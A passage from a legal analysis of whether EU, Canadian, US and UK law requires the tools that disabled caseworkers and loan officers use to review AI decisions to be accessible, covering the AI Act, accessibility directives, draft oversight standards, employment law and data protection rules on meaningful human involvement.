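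Article 26 requires the deployer, here the benefits office, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. The Act does not define support. For a blind caseworker, it could reasonably include a screen reader, training that works with it and enough time per claim, but an office could also take it to mean a telephone helpdesk. Article 26 itself does not mention accessibility. It leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems* shows, so a provider can recommend a maximum workload but does not manage the office.

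A deployer can become a provider without writing any software. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that this happens when an organisation uses a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk purpose, puts its own brand on someone else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. If the benefits office asked a general chatbot to rate claims instead of buying scores, it would take on the provider's accessibility duty under Article 16(l).

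### Does Article 16(l) reach an internal review tool?

The first directive in Article 16(l) is *Directive (EU) 2016/2102* (2016), usually called the Web Accessibility Directive. It covers the websites of public sector bodies. This includes intranets, unless they date from before 23 September 2019 and have not been substantially revised since. The directive covers these bodies' mobile apps only if they are for the general public, and it does not cover desktop programs. A caseworker's rights under this directive may therefore depend on whether the review screen opens in a browser.

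The directive also exempts third-party content that the public body did not fund or develop and does not control. A claimant's letter could qualify, at least when it arrives. The office might then be legally required to provide an accessible Override button but not required by this directive to make the letter readable.

The second directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/882* (2019), is better known as the European Accessibility Act. It applies to "certain products and services", among them computers and phones for consumers, cash machines, ticket machines, e-books, online shops and consumer banking. Eduverse's *Accessibility duty and economic-operator obligations* reproduces the Act's central duty, which applies to businesses when they place these products on the market or provide these services. Software that a company's employees use to review cases is not on the Act's list.

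A public office's browser-based review screen therefore falls under the first directive, but a private company's internal review tool seems to fall under neither. The dispute is whether Article 16(l) still requires the private tool's provider to meet the accessibility requirements.

*EU AI Act*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, supports the narrow reading, explaining that the accessibility requirements apply where a high-risk system falls within the scope of EU accessibility law. Its examples are consumer devices, self-service terminals, transport booking, consumer banking and online shopping. It does not discuss internal review tools, but its test would exclude most of those in private companies. The phrase "in accordance with" the directives also supports this reading, since a tool cannot breach a directive that does not cover it.

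Even on this reading, Article 16(l) adds an obligation on the provider that sells the system, whereas the Web Accessibility Directive binds the public body that buys it. A provider that breaches Article 16 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

Hogan Lovells also warns that an inaccessible alert or instruction could lead to liability for a defective product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. The directive matters for a medical system whose alarm a blind nurse cannot hear or feel. It would do little for the benefits claimant, because it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for late payments.

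The broader reading starts from Recital 80, which calls for full and equal access for everyone "potentially affected by or using AI technologies". A caseworker who checks an AI's scores is using the technology. The recital also calls for compliance with accessibility requirements, "including" the two directives, which suggests that the directives are not the only source of those requirements.

The wording of Article 16 also gives this reading some support. Other points in the list have conditions, such as the provider's duty to keep a system's logs only "when under their control". Point (l) has none and refers to "the high-risk AI system". The legislators could have added "where applicable" if they had wanted point (l) to apply only to systems that the directives already cover.

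The narrow reading would also leave out many of the systems the Act was written to control. Companies buy CV-sorting software for their recruiters and credit-scoring software for their loan officers, and consumers never see either screen. It would be odd if Article 14 required effective oversight of these systems but Article 16(l) did not cover the people overseeing them.

There are two serious objections. A recital can help interpret an unclear article, but it can't extend a directive that legislators deliberately limited to certain products and services. Providers also need to know what they must comply with, and the European Accessibility Act has no chapter on case-review software.

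The second objection is easier to answer because Annex I of the European Accessibility Act ends with a list of functional performance criteria much like the one in EN 301 549. These criteria apply to functions that the annex's more specific requirements do not address. On the broader reading, a tester could apply them to the Override button, and EN 301 549 would supply the technical detail.

In the European Disability Forum's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), the Forum and allied groups asked for accessibility in all AI systems and in how organisations use them, whatever the level of risk. They pointed out that smart home appliances would not normally count as high-risk, though a disabled person may depend on them. They wrote this when the draft Act had no compulsory accessibility requirement, so they were not interpreting Article 16(l). The legislators later added an accessibility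 duty for providers of high-risk systems, but no matching duty for deployers.

The Forum's paper still contains a useful argument for the broader reading. Under Article 24 of the European Accessibility Act, a product that meets the requirements in Annex I normally counts as meeting accessibility obligations in other EU laws. The legislators therefore expected other laws to apply those requirements to products outside the original list. The Forum cites the recast regulation on rail passengers' rights as one that refers to the Act. But the fact that other laws can apply the requirements does not prove that Article 16(l) does, and its wording fits either reading.

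The Commission may not settle the matter soon. The Omnibus requires it to issue guidelines on articles including 8 to 15, 25 and 26, but not on Article 16. However, the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers among the Commission's plans for 2026, and these could cover the point.

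### The benefits office and the private lender

If the benefits office's review screen runs in a browser and dates from 2022, the Web Accessibility Directive already covers it, and both readings of Article 16(l) will require its provider to make it accessible once the AI Act applies. If the office used a desktop program instead, the directive would not cover it, and only the broader reading would require the provider to make it accessible to the caseworker.

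In a harder case, a lender's AI scores a loan application as risky because the applicant's income was irregular, and a loan officer who uses a screen magnifier has to approve or refuse the loan. Consumer credit is a banking service under the European Accessibility Act, so the website where the applicant asks for the loan must be accessible. The directive's banking requirements concern what customers have to use and understand, such as identification and payment, and not back-office tools like the loan officer's screen, although one could argue that the officer's review is part of the service.

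| Rule | Benefits office, browser-based screen | Private lender, internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 16(l), narrow reading | Applies | Probably does not apply |
| Article 16(l), broader reading | Applies | Applies |
| Article 14 | Applies | Applies |
| Article 26 | Applies | Applies |
| AI Act deadline for an unchanged older system | 2 August 2030 | None |
| Employment Equality Directive | Applies now | Applies now |

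The lender's provider would be unwise to rely on the narrow reading. Article 14 applies under either reading, and a loan officer who cannot find the control for rejecting a score cannot oversee the system effectively. The provider may also want to sell the product to a public bank, where the Web Accessibility Directive could apply, and making one accessible version is likely to cost less than maintaining two.

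### What employment law adds

The Employment Equality Directive (2000/78/EC) is the oldest of these laws and in some ways the most useful to the loan officer. It covers public and private employers and applies to all kinds of software, whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It has been in force for years, so a disabled reviewer does not have to wait until 2027 or 2030.

Article 5 of the directive requires employers to provide reasonable accommodation, which means taking appropriate measures, where a particular case calls for them, so that a disabled person can get a job, do it and advance in it. An employer can refuse only if the burden would be disproportionate given the cost, the organisation's resources and any public funding. Examples in the recitals include adapting equipment, working hours and the distribution of tasks. For the blind caseworker, that could mean a text version of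 the explanation chart and a lower daily quota.

The directive is weaker than Article 16(l) in two respects. It binds the employer, who may have no access to the software's code, and not the provider. The duty to accommodate also normally starts with one person's needs, so a lender with no blind loan officers may buy an inaccessible tool and discover the problem only after hiring someone who cannot use it, which accessibility by design is meant to prevent.

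Article 26 of the AI Act lets a deployer choose who oversees the system, but Article 26(3) leaves the deployer's duties under other laws intact. An office might meet the Act's oversight requirement by giving AI-flagged claims only to sighted caseworkers, but it would risk a discrimination claim if it moved a blind caseworker to other work when it could reasonably have made the review screen accessible.

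The Omnibus also makes it easier to investigate such a case. Under the revised Article 77, a national body that enforces non-discrimination law can ask the authority supervising the AI system for the documents it needs. That authority can then request them from the provider or deployer. An equality body investigating the loan officer's complaint could use this process to find out whether anyone had tested the tool with a magnifier.

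### The draft standard on human oversight

Article 14 leaves details such as how large a button should be, or how quickly a reviewer must be able to stop a system, to harmonised standards. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it benefits from what the European Ombudsman describes as a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

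The scope of prEN 18229-3, the planned standard on oversight, has narrowed more than once. Guidance from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), still referred to a draft that combined oversight with logging and transparency. In March 2026, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from Serbia's standards body, paired oversight with transparency alone. The version that Germany's standards body released in August, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only human oversight. The standard is mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*.

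None of the headings in its contents list mentions accessibility, though the clauses beneath them may. Several headings cover problems that are worse for disabled reviewers:

| Heading in the draft | What a disabled reviewer would need from it |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | A time that allows for a screen reader or switch, not only a mouse |
| Overload and conflict | A workload limit based on each reviewer's own pace |
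| Testing for automation bias | Tests in which reviewers use their own assistive technology |
| Disregard, Override and Reverse | Functions that work by keyboard and voice and confirm the result |
| Safe state transition | A stop control that is quick to reach, and a readable list of what the system has already done |

The reaction timeframe could do the most harm if the standard does not account for disabled reviewers. Suppose a provider measures how long sighted testers take to notice an alert and stop the system, finds that eight seconds is typical, and designs the system to allow ten. A switch user who needs 20 seconds could not stop the system in time, even though it conforms to the standard. The draft also has a clause on cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. A provider should not be able to use this clause for a system that people could stop in time if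 the control were accessible.

The draft sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Assistive technology has to work differently for each. A screen reader user who reviews past decisions can go through the records in any order, but an alert has to interrupt whatever the screen reader is announcing. Continuous monitoring is probably the hardest to support, because a screen reader presents one item at a time while the display keeps changing.

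Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is the only heading with interface requirements. Article 14(5) normally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Comparing faces is one of the few review tasks that an accessible screen cannot make possible for everyone, because a text description cannot safely replace seeing the two faces.

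Public comments on the draft closed on 7 October 2026, according to DIN, and no outcome seems to have appeared by early December. The standards bodies still have to address the comments and approve a final text, so they can still add accessibility to the clauses if it is missing. The EDPS checklist already includes accessibility testing and shows that the addition can be short.

A provider could follow every clause of prEN 18229-3, the human oversight standard, and still breach the accessibility duty in Article 16(l). The presumption of conformity covers the AI Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but Article 16(l) is in a different part of the Act. For accessibility, the provider needs to follow EN 301 549. The revised version, 4.1.1, should take legal effect almost a year before the AI Act's rules start to apply, so a provider designing a review screen now should work to that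 version.

CEN's *prEN 17161* (2025), a draft standard on managing accessibility throughout an organisation, could help a provider involve disabled people from the start. But it covers how the organisation works, so following it would not prove that a particular Override button has an accessible name.

### What the affected person can ask for

The claimant and the loan applicant also have rights, which can depend on whether the reviewer's screen works. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation permits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions, as a benefits law might,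 must include suitable safeguards.

Article 22 can still apply to a decision that a human has signed. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. If an inaccessible screen lets a loan officer read the score but not the applicant's documents, the officer has little else to draw on, so Article 22 could restrict a decision that the lender records as human. No court seems to have considered that argument, but it gives lenders another reason to make the screen accessible.

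The AI Act also requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, as Better Regulation's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* summarises. Under Article 86, a person significantly and adversely affected by such a decision can also ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If the benefits office holds the May payment, the claimant can ask why, and the office will probably ask the caseworker who pressed Accept. A caseworker whose screen reader announced "0.82" and then "image" cannot tell the claimant which facts raised the score, or why the letter about the arrears made no difference.

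## Rules in Canada, the United States and the United Kingdom

Of these three countries, only Canada has a text that deals directly with disabled people who oversee AI systems, and that text is voluntary. The United States and the United Kingdom have binding disability laws, which protect the reviewer. The UK and California also define what counts as real human involvement in a decision, but those rules protect the person the decision affects. No study seems to have examined how any of these rules affect disabled reviewers, so the evidence consists of legal texts, regulators' guidance and law firms' commentary.

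### Canada's standard on accessible AI

*Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) is a national standard from Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body that works under the Accessible Canada Act. Clause 10.1.3 covers disabled people "engaged in oversight of AI systems". It requires accessible tools and processes for assessing, monitoring, reporting problems with, evaluating and improving these systems. At a minimum, the tools and processes must meet the relevant clauses of EN 301 549.

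A dashboard that a supervisor uses to monitor the scoring system's error rate clearly falls under this clause. The caseworker's review screen is a less certain case, because the caseworker is judging one claim rather than the AI system. Every override is arguably also an assessment of the system, but the screen may be covered even without that argument, since clause 10 begins by requiring accessible tools for using AI systems as well as for monitoring them. Clause 10.2 also applies EN 301 549 to the outputs of AI systems that affect employees or the public, which would include the 0.82 and the explanation chart.

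The clauses apply less clearly to the payslip and the letter, which are neither AI tools nor AI outputs. Clause 12 requires an organisation's AI processes to be accessible to its employees, which could include how the office scans and files documents, but no clause plainly requires the evidence itself to be readable.

Clause 10.2.1 covers explanations of the system as a whole. Before an office starts using an AI system, it must publish what the system does, how it reaches decisions, what the risks are and how people can contest the results. This information has to stay up to date, meet EN 301 549 and follow a separate Canadian standard on plain language. The caseworker should learn from it that the scoring system does not read letters. The clause does not plainly require an explanation of each score, but if the office provides one as part of the AI's output, clause 10.2 requires it to be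 accessible.

Clause 11.4.3 lets clients, employees and others affected by an AI-assisted decision ask for an equally complete and timely alternative. They can choose whether it works without AI or uses AI with "direct human oversight and verification". If a claimant chooses human verification but the caseworker's screen reader announces the letter as "image", the claimant gets the process they asked for, but the caseworker still can't tell why the AI is wrong. The clause therefore works only if the office has also followed clause 10.

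Clause 12.13.3 may be the most demanding rule for the benefits office. If a system degrades so that it no longer meets the accessibility criteria, the organisation must stop using it until someone fixes the barrier. An update that removed the Override button's accessible name could therefore force the whole office to decide claims without the AI. This gives the office a strong incentive to test updates first, but the rule is voluntary, and an office with a long queue might well ignore it.

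Canada's standard on accessible and equitable AI is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory for a particular organisation. Accessibility Standards Canada cannot enforce its standards, and organisations can use this one "in whole or in part", according to the agency's *Canada releases world's first standard on accessible and equitable AI*. The law firm Baker Botts still expects buyers to write parts of the standard into their contracts, according to its *Canada Releases Accessibility Standard for Artificial Intelligence*.

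The standard puts process and intended outcomes before precise technical tests. According to its introduction, disabled people's needs are too varied, and AI changes too fast, for technical precision to work, and more detailed guidance will come later. This approach makes sense for questions such as whether an AI system treats disabled claimants fairly, but it is less convincing for a review screen, where a fault such as a missing button name can be tested precisely. The standard avoids most of this problem by borrowing EN 301 549, but it also requires tools to meet the functional performance statements in EN 301 549, which are not testable.

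The standard requires organisations to involve disabled people in testing and to pay them fairly. It also calls for separate accuracy figures for the disabled people an AI system makes decisions about. It doesn't call for similar figures for disabled reviewers, so an office could follow every clause without learning whether its blind caseworker catches as many errors as sighted colleagues do.

### Canada's duty to accommodate

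A Canadian caseworker's binding protection comes from human rights law. The Canadian Human Rights Act covers the federal government and federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines, and provincial codes cover most other employers. The federal Act requires employers to accommodate disabled employees up to the point of undue hardship, which depends on health, safety and cost. An employee can complain to the Canadian Human Rights Commission, which can refer the case to a tribunal.

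The employer's duty covers documents such as payslips as well as the software's buttons, because it starts from what the employee needs to do the job. A blind caseworker could ask for checked text versions of scanned documents, a working Override button and more time. But the employer only has to find a reasonable solution for that person, which may leave the software unchanged.

Federal departments must also follow the Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which sorts systems into four levels by their impact. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision, but the rule does not require the interface they use to be accessible. A department could comply by assigning a caseworker who cannot open the evidence, and only the duty to accommodate would provide grounds for objecting.

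### United States: federal agencies and Section 508

In the US, a caseworker's rights depend on their employer. If the benefits office is a federal agency, such as the Social Security Administration, the most useful law is Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act. It requires federal agencies to buy, build, maintain and use technology that gives disabled employees access comparable to that of their colleagues, unless this would be an undue burden. It therefore applies to internal software, and employees don't have to request an accommodation first.

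The current Section 508 standards apply WCAG 2.0 levels A and AA to websites, software and electronic documents. An Override button without an accessible name would fail them. The standards probably do not cover the claimant's letter, because a document that is not for the public is covered only if it is one of certain kinds of official agency communication, such as a benefit notice or training material, and a claimant's letter does not come from the agency.

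A disabled employee can file a Section 508 complaint with the agency, and the remedies are the same as those under Section 504 of the same Act. The US Access Board writes the standards but does not enforce them. The supplier has no direct duty under Section 508, so the agency has to put the requirements into the supplier's contract. For personal accommodations, such as a lower quota or a particular screen reader, a federal caseworker relies on Section 501, because the employment title of the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) does not cover federal agencies.

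### United States: other employers and the ADA

Title I of the ADA covers private, state and local employers with at least 15 employees. These employers must provide reasonable accommodation to a qualified disabled employee unless it would cause undue hardship. The statute's examples include modified equipment, changed work schedules and qualified readers. An employee normally has to file a charge with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) before suing. The EEOC can sue private employers, and the Department of Justice can sue state and local ones.

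Title I does not set a technical standard for software. The benefits office could repair the review screen or hire someone to read the payslip and letter aloud. If both would work, EEOC guidance lets the employer choose. Hiring a reader may be a good accommodation, but the caseworker can then check the AI only when the reader is available, and the next blind caseworker will face the same inaccessible screen.

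The quota is a bigger problem. Under the EEOC's guidance, employers do not have to lower a production standard that they apply to everyone, but they may have to provide an accommodation that helps a disabled employee meet it. A blind caseworker who can properly review 46 claims a day therefore has a weak case for reducing the quota of 70, but a stronger one for better software, text versions of the documents or a reader. If the office's own inaccessible software causes the delay, the office should fix it before judging the caseworker's output. An employer may also lower the quota voluntarily.

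Title II covers the services, programmes and activities of state and local governments. In 2024 the Department of Justice adopted a rule under it that requires their web content and mobile apps to meet WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA. The rule also covers content that a contractor provides for a public body. The first deadline was 24 April 2026, but four days earlier the department's *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) postponed it. Public bodies that serve at least 50,000 people now have until 26 April 2027. Smaller bodies and special district governments, which provide a limited set of services such as water supply, have until 26 April 2028.

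The Department of Justice said it had overestimated both the staff available and the technology. It found that generative AI could not yet reliably repair inaccessible content at scale, and that public bodies were using AI to produce large amounts of new content that might also be inaccessible. Accessibility organisations objected that even complex technology can be accessible if designers plan for it from the start. That argument is much stronger for a review tool an office has yet to buy than for thousands of old documents.

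The dates could change again, because the department plans to reconsider the rule's substance and may propose amendments. Public bodies still have a general duty under Title II to make online services accessible. Sims (2026), in *Extended ADA Title II deadline demands a focus on procurement*, treated the new deadline as still in place in November and called it a tight timeline.

The web rule clearly covers a website on which a claimant applies for benefits or reads a decision, but it probably does not help the caseworker. The Justice Department's regulations generally leave employment questions to Title I, so a screen that only employees use probably falls outside the rule. The rule's broad wording, which covers content that a public body "provides or makes available", leaves some room to argue otherwise.

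Even if the rule covered the review screen, it might not cover the evidence. Mondaq's *DOJ Extends Public Entities' Compliance Deadline For ADA-Related Website Accessibility* (2026) lists exceptions including individualised documents behind a password and content that third parties post without an arrangement with the public body. The claimant's letter could fall under either. These exceptions make sense for a website, where a claimant can ask for an accessible copy of their own document. A caseworker who asked for a copy would lose most of the six minutes waiting for it, and might not know to ask.

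Private individuals can sue under Title II for a court order and legal fees. The Justice Department gave this as a reason for changing the dates formally, since a promise not to enforce the rule would not have stopped private lawsuits.

### Section 504 and federal money

Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act prohibits disability discrimination in programmes that receive federal money and in those that federal agencies run themselves. It covers a federally funded state benefits office, or a federally funded private hospital that uses AI to help decide who gets treatment. For employment, it applies the same standards as Title I of the ADA, so a caseworker can claim reasonable accommodation under either law. The funding agency can investigate and, ultimately, withdraw the money, and individuals can sue.

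The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has its own web and app rule for organisations it funds, which uses the same WCAG version as the Justice Department's rule. Like the Justice Department, HHS has postponed its deadlines. Its *Extension of Compliance Dates for Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability* (2026) gives organisations with 15 or more employees an extra year from the original deadline of 11 May 2026. The American Hospital Association's summary (AHA, 2026) lists the new dates as 11 May 2027 for these organisations and 10 May 2028 for smaller ones.

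A state office could therefore have two web accessibility deadlines within three weeks of each other in 2027, one because it is a public body and one because HHS funds some of its benefits. Neither rule clearly requires the caseworker's screen to be accessible, because both leave open whether they cover software that only employees use.

### How California defines human involvement

California's privacy regulations cover businesses that use automated decision-making technology for significant decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Businesses that already use it must comply by 1 January 2027. The definition covers technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that the business uses the output without human involvement. For a person's involvement to count, that person must:

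- know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision
- review and analyse the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A business that meets all three conditions avoids the duties for automated decisions, such as giving people notice and, in many cases, letting them opt out, so it has a reason to claim that somebody reviews every case. Suppose a company uses an AI score to reject job applicants, and a blind recruiter must approve each rejection. The recruiter knows what the score means and has the authority to change the decision, but cannot analyse the applicant's certificates because they are scanned images. The review therefore fails the second condition, and the company may owe applicants notice and a way to opt out.

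The regulations require notices to consumers to be reasonably accessible to disabled people, and online notices should follow a recognised standard such as WCAG 2.1. They set no such requirement for the reviewer's screen. The state privacy agency and the attorney general enforce the rules, so the recruiter cannot use them to demand a more accessible screen.

They would not help the benefits caseworker either, because California's privacy law applies to certain businesses and not to public agencies. The law might apply to the private lender, although it exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

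A separate set of California rules on employment discrimination does address how automated systems affect disabled people. For example, an automated test of reaction time may disadvantage disabled job applicants, and the employer may have to offer an accommodation. This protects the person the AI assesses but doesn't cover the person who has to check its assessment.

### United Kingdom: reasonable adjustments and accessible websites

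The Equality Act 2010 covers employers of any size in England, Wales and Scotland, while Northern Ireland has separate disability legislation. An employer must make reasonable adjustments when a working practice, a physical feature or the lack of an aid puts a disabled employee at a substantial disadvantage. The employer cannot charge the employee for the adjustment. The employee can take a claim to an employment tribunal.

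Because a quota of 70 claims a day is a working practice, a tribunal can ask whether the office should have reduced it to 46, taking into account the cost and the effect on other staff. A British caseworker therefore starts from a better position than an American one under the EEOC's guidance, though a tribunal might still find the reduction unreasonable in a very small office.

Under the Act, if the disadvantage concerns how an employer provides information, reasonable steps include providing it in an accessible format. The claimant wrote the letter, but the office gives it to the caseworker as information for the job, so the duty arguably covers it. No technical standard for websites covers the letter as directly.

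The main weakness, as in EU employment law, is timing. The Act requires service providers to anticipate the needs of disabled members of the public, but an employer's duty to an employee arises only when the employer knows, or should reasonably know, that the person has a disability and is at a disadvantage. As a public body, the office must at least consider disability equality when it buys a review tool, but this does not guarantee a particular result.

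The UK's public-sector accessibility regulations of 2018 fill part of this gap. They implemented the EU's Web Accessibility Directive, stayed in force after Brexit and have much the same scope as the directive. They therefore probably cover a recent review screen that runs in a browser but not desktop software, and they may not cover the claimant's letter.

The Government Digital Service monitors public-sector websites against WCAG 2.2 at level AA. The Equality and Human Rights Commission can take enforcement action in Great Britain, because a failure to meet the public-sector accessibility regulations counts as a failure to make reasonable adjustments. The regulations do not apply to private lenders, so a loan officer at a private lender has to rely on the Equality Act alone.

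The faults a tester can report under each rule depend on which version of WCAG the rule uses. For example, the Canadian standard refers to the 2021 edition of EN 301 549, which uses WCAG 2.1, even though a newer European edition exists.

| Fault on a browser-based review screen | Section 508 (WCAG 2.0) | ADA web rule and Canadian standard (WCAG 2.1) | UK regulations (WCAG 2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
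| The Override button has no accessible name | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| "Override recorded" appears, but a screen reader cannot detect it | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| A mouse user can move a claim only by dragging it | Passes | Passes | Fails |

A fault in an interface can be a reason for an accommodation even if it doesn't violate an accessibility standard. For example, a federal caseworker with a tremor who keeps dropping claims in the wrong column could ask for a "Move to" menu, even though Section 508 does not specifically require one.

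### United Kingdom: "meaningful human involvement"

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions from 5 February 2026. According to Mondaq's *UK Data Protection And Privacy Reform Goes Live* (2026), the Act replaced a general prohibition with permission if certain safeguards are in place. People must receive information about significant decisions and be able to challenge them, give their views and obtain human intervention. These rules apply when there is "no meaningful human involvement".

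The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, published draft guidance on that phrase in March 2026. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) lists five things the human should do or have:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
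- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision

These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the human was involved. In one of the draft's examples, a system sets someone's benefit payment without meaningful human involvement, so the rules apply. In another, a time-recording system reports that an employee is often late, but a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, which counts as meaningful involvement.

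If the benefits caseworker can read the file, they resemble the manager. If they can read only the 0.82, they may have training, authority and a working Override button but still fail the fifth criterion, because they cannot take the payslip into account. The chapter does not mention disabled reviewers or accessible tools, but an inaccessible screen could affect the decision's legal status here, as it could under the EU's data protection rules.

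The office could respond that the caseworker did influence the outcome and that the law does not require a perfect review. That may be enough if the unreadable document was minor, but it is a poor answer here because the outcome depends on the arrears letter.

The ICO's draft also requires human involvement to come before the organisation applies the decision. If the software automatically holds every flagged payment that nobody has reviewed by four o'clock, a caseworker who releases one the next morning is correcting an automated decision, however carefully they review it. A blind caseworker with the same quota as everyone else is more likely to have unreviewed payments left at four o'clock.

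The consequences are more serious if the file contains health information, as a disability benefit claim normally would. Organisations can use such data to make significant automated decisions only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides a basis and a condition of substantial public interest also applies. If the caseworker's review was not meaningful and the office had assumed that it did not need to meet these requirements, it may have had no right to make the decision.

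Police forces and other law enforcement bodies have a parallel rule, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), as amended by the 2025 Act. It uses the same test of meaningful involvement but covers only decisions with adverse effects. The general rule also covers favourable decisions, so if the benefits office lets its system release low-risk payments without review, those approvals can be significant automated decisions for which the office needs to provide the safeguards.

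The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft in late 2026. The ICO closed its consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). Mondaq expected the final guidance in the summer (*The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, 2026), but in November the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described it as forthcoming. The ICO must also write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq does not expect to take effect before 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, so its wording will matter more than that of the guidance.

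A practical reason to make the wording clearer is that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently, according to evidence referred to in the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft. An organisation that is unsure what any reviewer must do is unlikely to have worked out what a blind reviewer needs in order to do it, although the evidence is not about disabled reviewers.

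### Where oversight law and disability law fail to meet

Suppose the caseworker cannot read the arrears letter because it is a scanned image, accepts the AI's flag, and the office holds the claimant's May payment. This harms both the caseworker and the claimant, but they have different rights.

| Benefits office | What the caseworker can use | What the claimant can use |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian federal department | Duty to accommodate | An appeal, and the directive's rule on human decisions if the system's impact level is high enough |
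| US federal agency | Sections 501 and 508 | An appeal, but no general right to meaningful human involvement |
| US state agency | ADA Title I and Section 504 | A benefits hearing |
| UK public body | Equality Act and, for a browser-based screen, the 2018 regulations | An appeal, and data protection safeguards if the review was not meaningful |

The claimant probably doesn't know that the caseworker uses a screen reader, and so has no reason to suspect that it caused the mistake. The caseworker may not know that the letter contained anything important. Each law can work as intended and still solve only half of the problem. If the claimant wins an appeal, the office may release the payment without finding out why the caseworker missed the letter. The office may also fix future files after the caseworker wins an accommodation, but never reopen past claims.

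An accommodation can also satisfy disability law without producing a good review. A sighted assistant who reads the AI's score first and then summarises the letter may help the caseworker finish on time, but could easily pass on any mistake the AI made.

The ICO could close much of this gap by stating in its final guidance or the code that reviewers must be able to read the relevant data and change the decision using their assistive technology. Clause 10.1.3 of the Canadian standard already offers model wording for the tools, but the ICO would also need to cover the evidence. When a caseworker reports an unreadable document, an office can already check which earlier claims contained similar documents and offer those claimants a new review.

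## Who must fix an inaccessible review tool

Suppose the caseworker reports three problems. The screen reader announces the Override button only as "button", it can't read the claimant's letter because the letter opens as an image, and the six-minute timer keeps running while a colleague reads the letter aloud. The supplier wrote the button's code, the office's post room scanned the letter, and the team manager set the timer. If the complaint reaches only one of them, the other two problems remain.

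| Fault | Who can repair it | What the office can do meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Override has no accessible name | Supplier | Write a screen reader script that names the button |
| An accessible mode exists but is switched off | The office's IT team | Switch it on for the people who need it |
| The letter is an image | Post room | Have a colleague read it aloud |
| The time limit is too short | Team manager | Suspend the limit for that caseworker |

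The evidence on who repairs accessibility faults comes from US government audits and from disputes over ordinary staff software. Most of these disputes predate AI review, and none seems to have centered on an AI recommendation. They involve disabled workers, including one who answered questions about benefit applications.

### What a conformance report proves

A supplier's conformance report lists each criterion in a standard and whether the product supports it fully, partly or not at all. A report might show full support for 49 of the 50 criteria in WCAG 2.1 at levels A and AA, with the remaining entry reading "4.1.2: partially supports, some icons lack names". If Override is one of those icons, a voice control user may be unable to reject the AI's output. The office has to ask the supplier which icons lack names and which product version, settings and assistive technology it used in testing.

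Many buyers don't check whether the systems they buy are accessible. *VA Needs to Prioritize Accessibility for Individuals with Disabilities* (2025), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), examined how the department had bought 30 important computer systems. The VA's accessibility office classed 26 of them as failing the Section 508 standards. The officials who bought them had relied on accessibility wording in the contracts and on suppliers' own declarations, without verifying either. One system, which the VA uses to train staff who process benefit claims, had headline text that screen readers could not identify.

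The inspector general did not test the systems and drew the sample from a database for tracking accessibility defects, so 26 out of 30 is not a failure rate for all VA software. The audit is more useful for explaining how the failures happened. About two-thirds of the purchasing staff had no formal training in Section 508 before they bought the systems. The department's handbook listed seven steps for buying accessible technology but did not make clear who should carry them out. The senior official who was supposed to write purchasing policy with the accessibility office told the auditors she had not known about that duty. The VA promised a clearer handbook by the end of December 2026.

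### What a contract can demand

The VA's new health record system, from Cerner (now part of Oracle), shows why it matters when a contract requires accessibility. According to the allegations summarised in *Santos v. McDonough*, the VA signed the contract in 2018 without making sure that the system worked with screen readers, and the contract required compatibility only at a later date.

In October 2019, the VA office in charge of the project asked for permission to leave accessible features out of the training. In a memo quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *Sources* (2025), the office argued that training has to match the real system, which lacked those features. The same year, a blind VA social worker named Laurette Santos reported that she could not even sign in with her screen reader, according to Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *VA sued in Federal court on Oracle Cerner EHR accessibility issues*.

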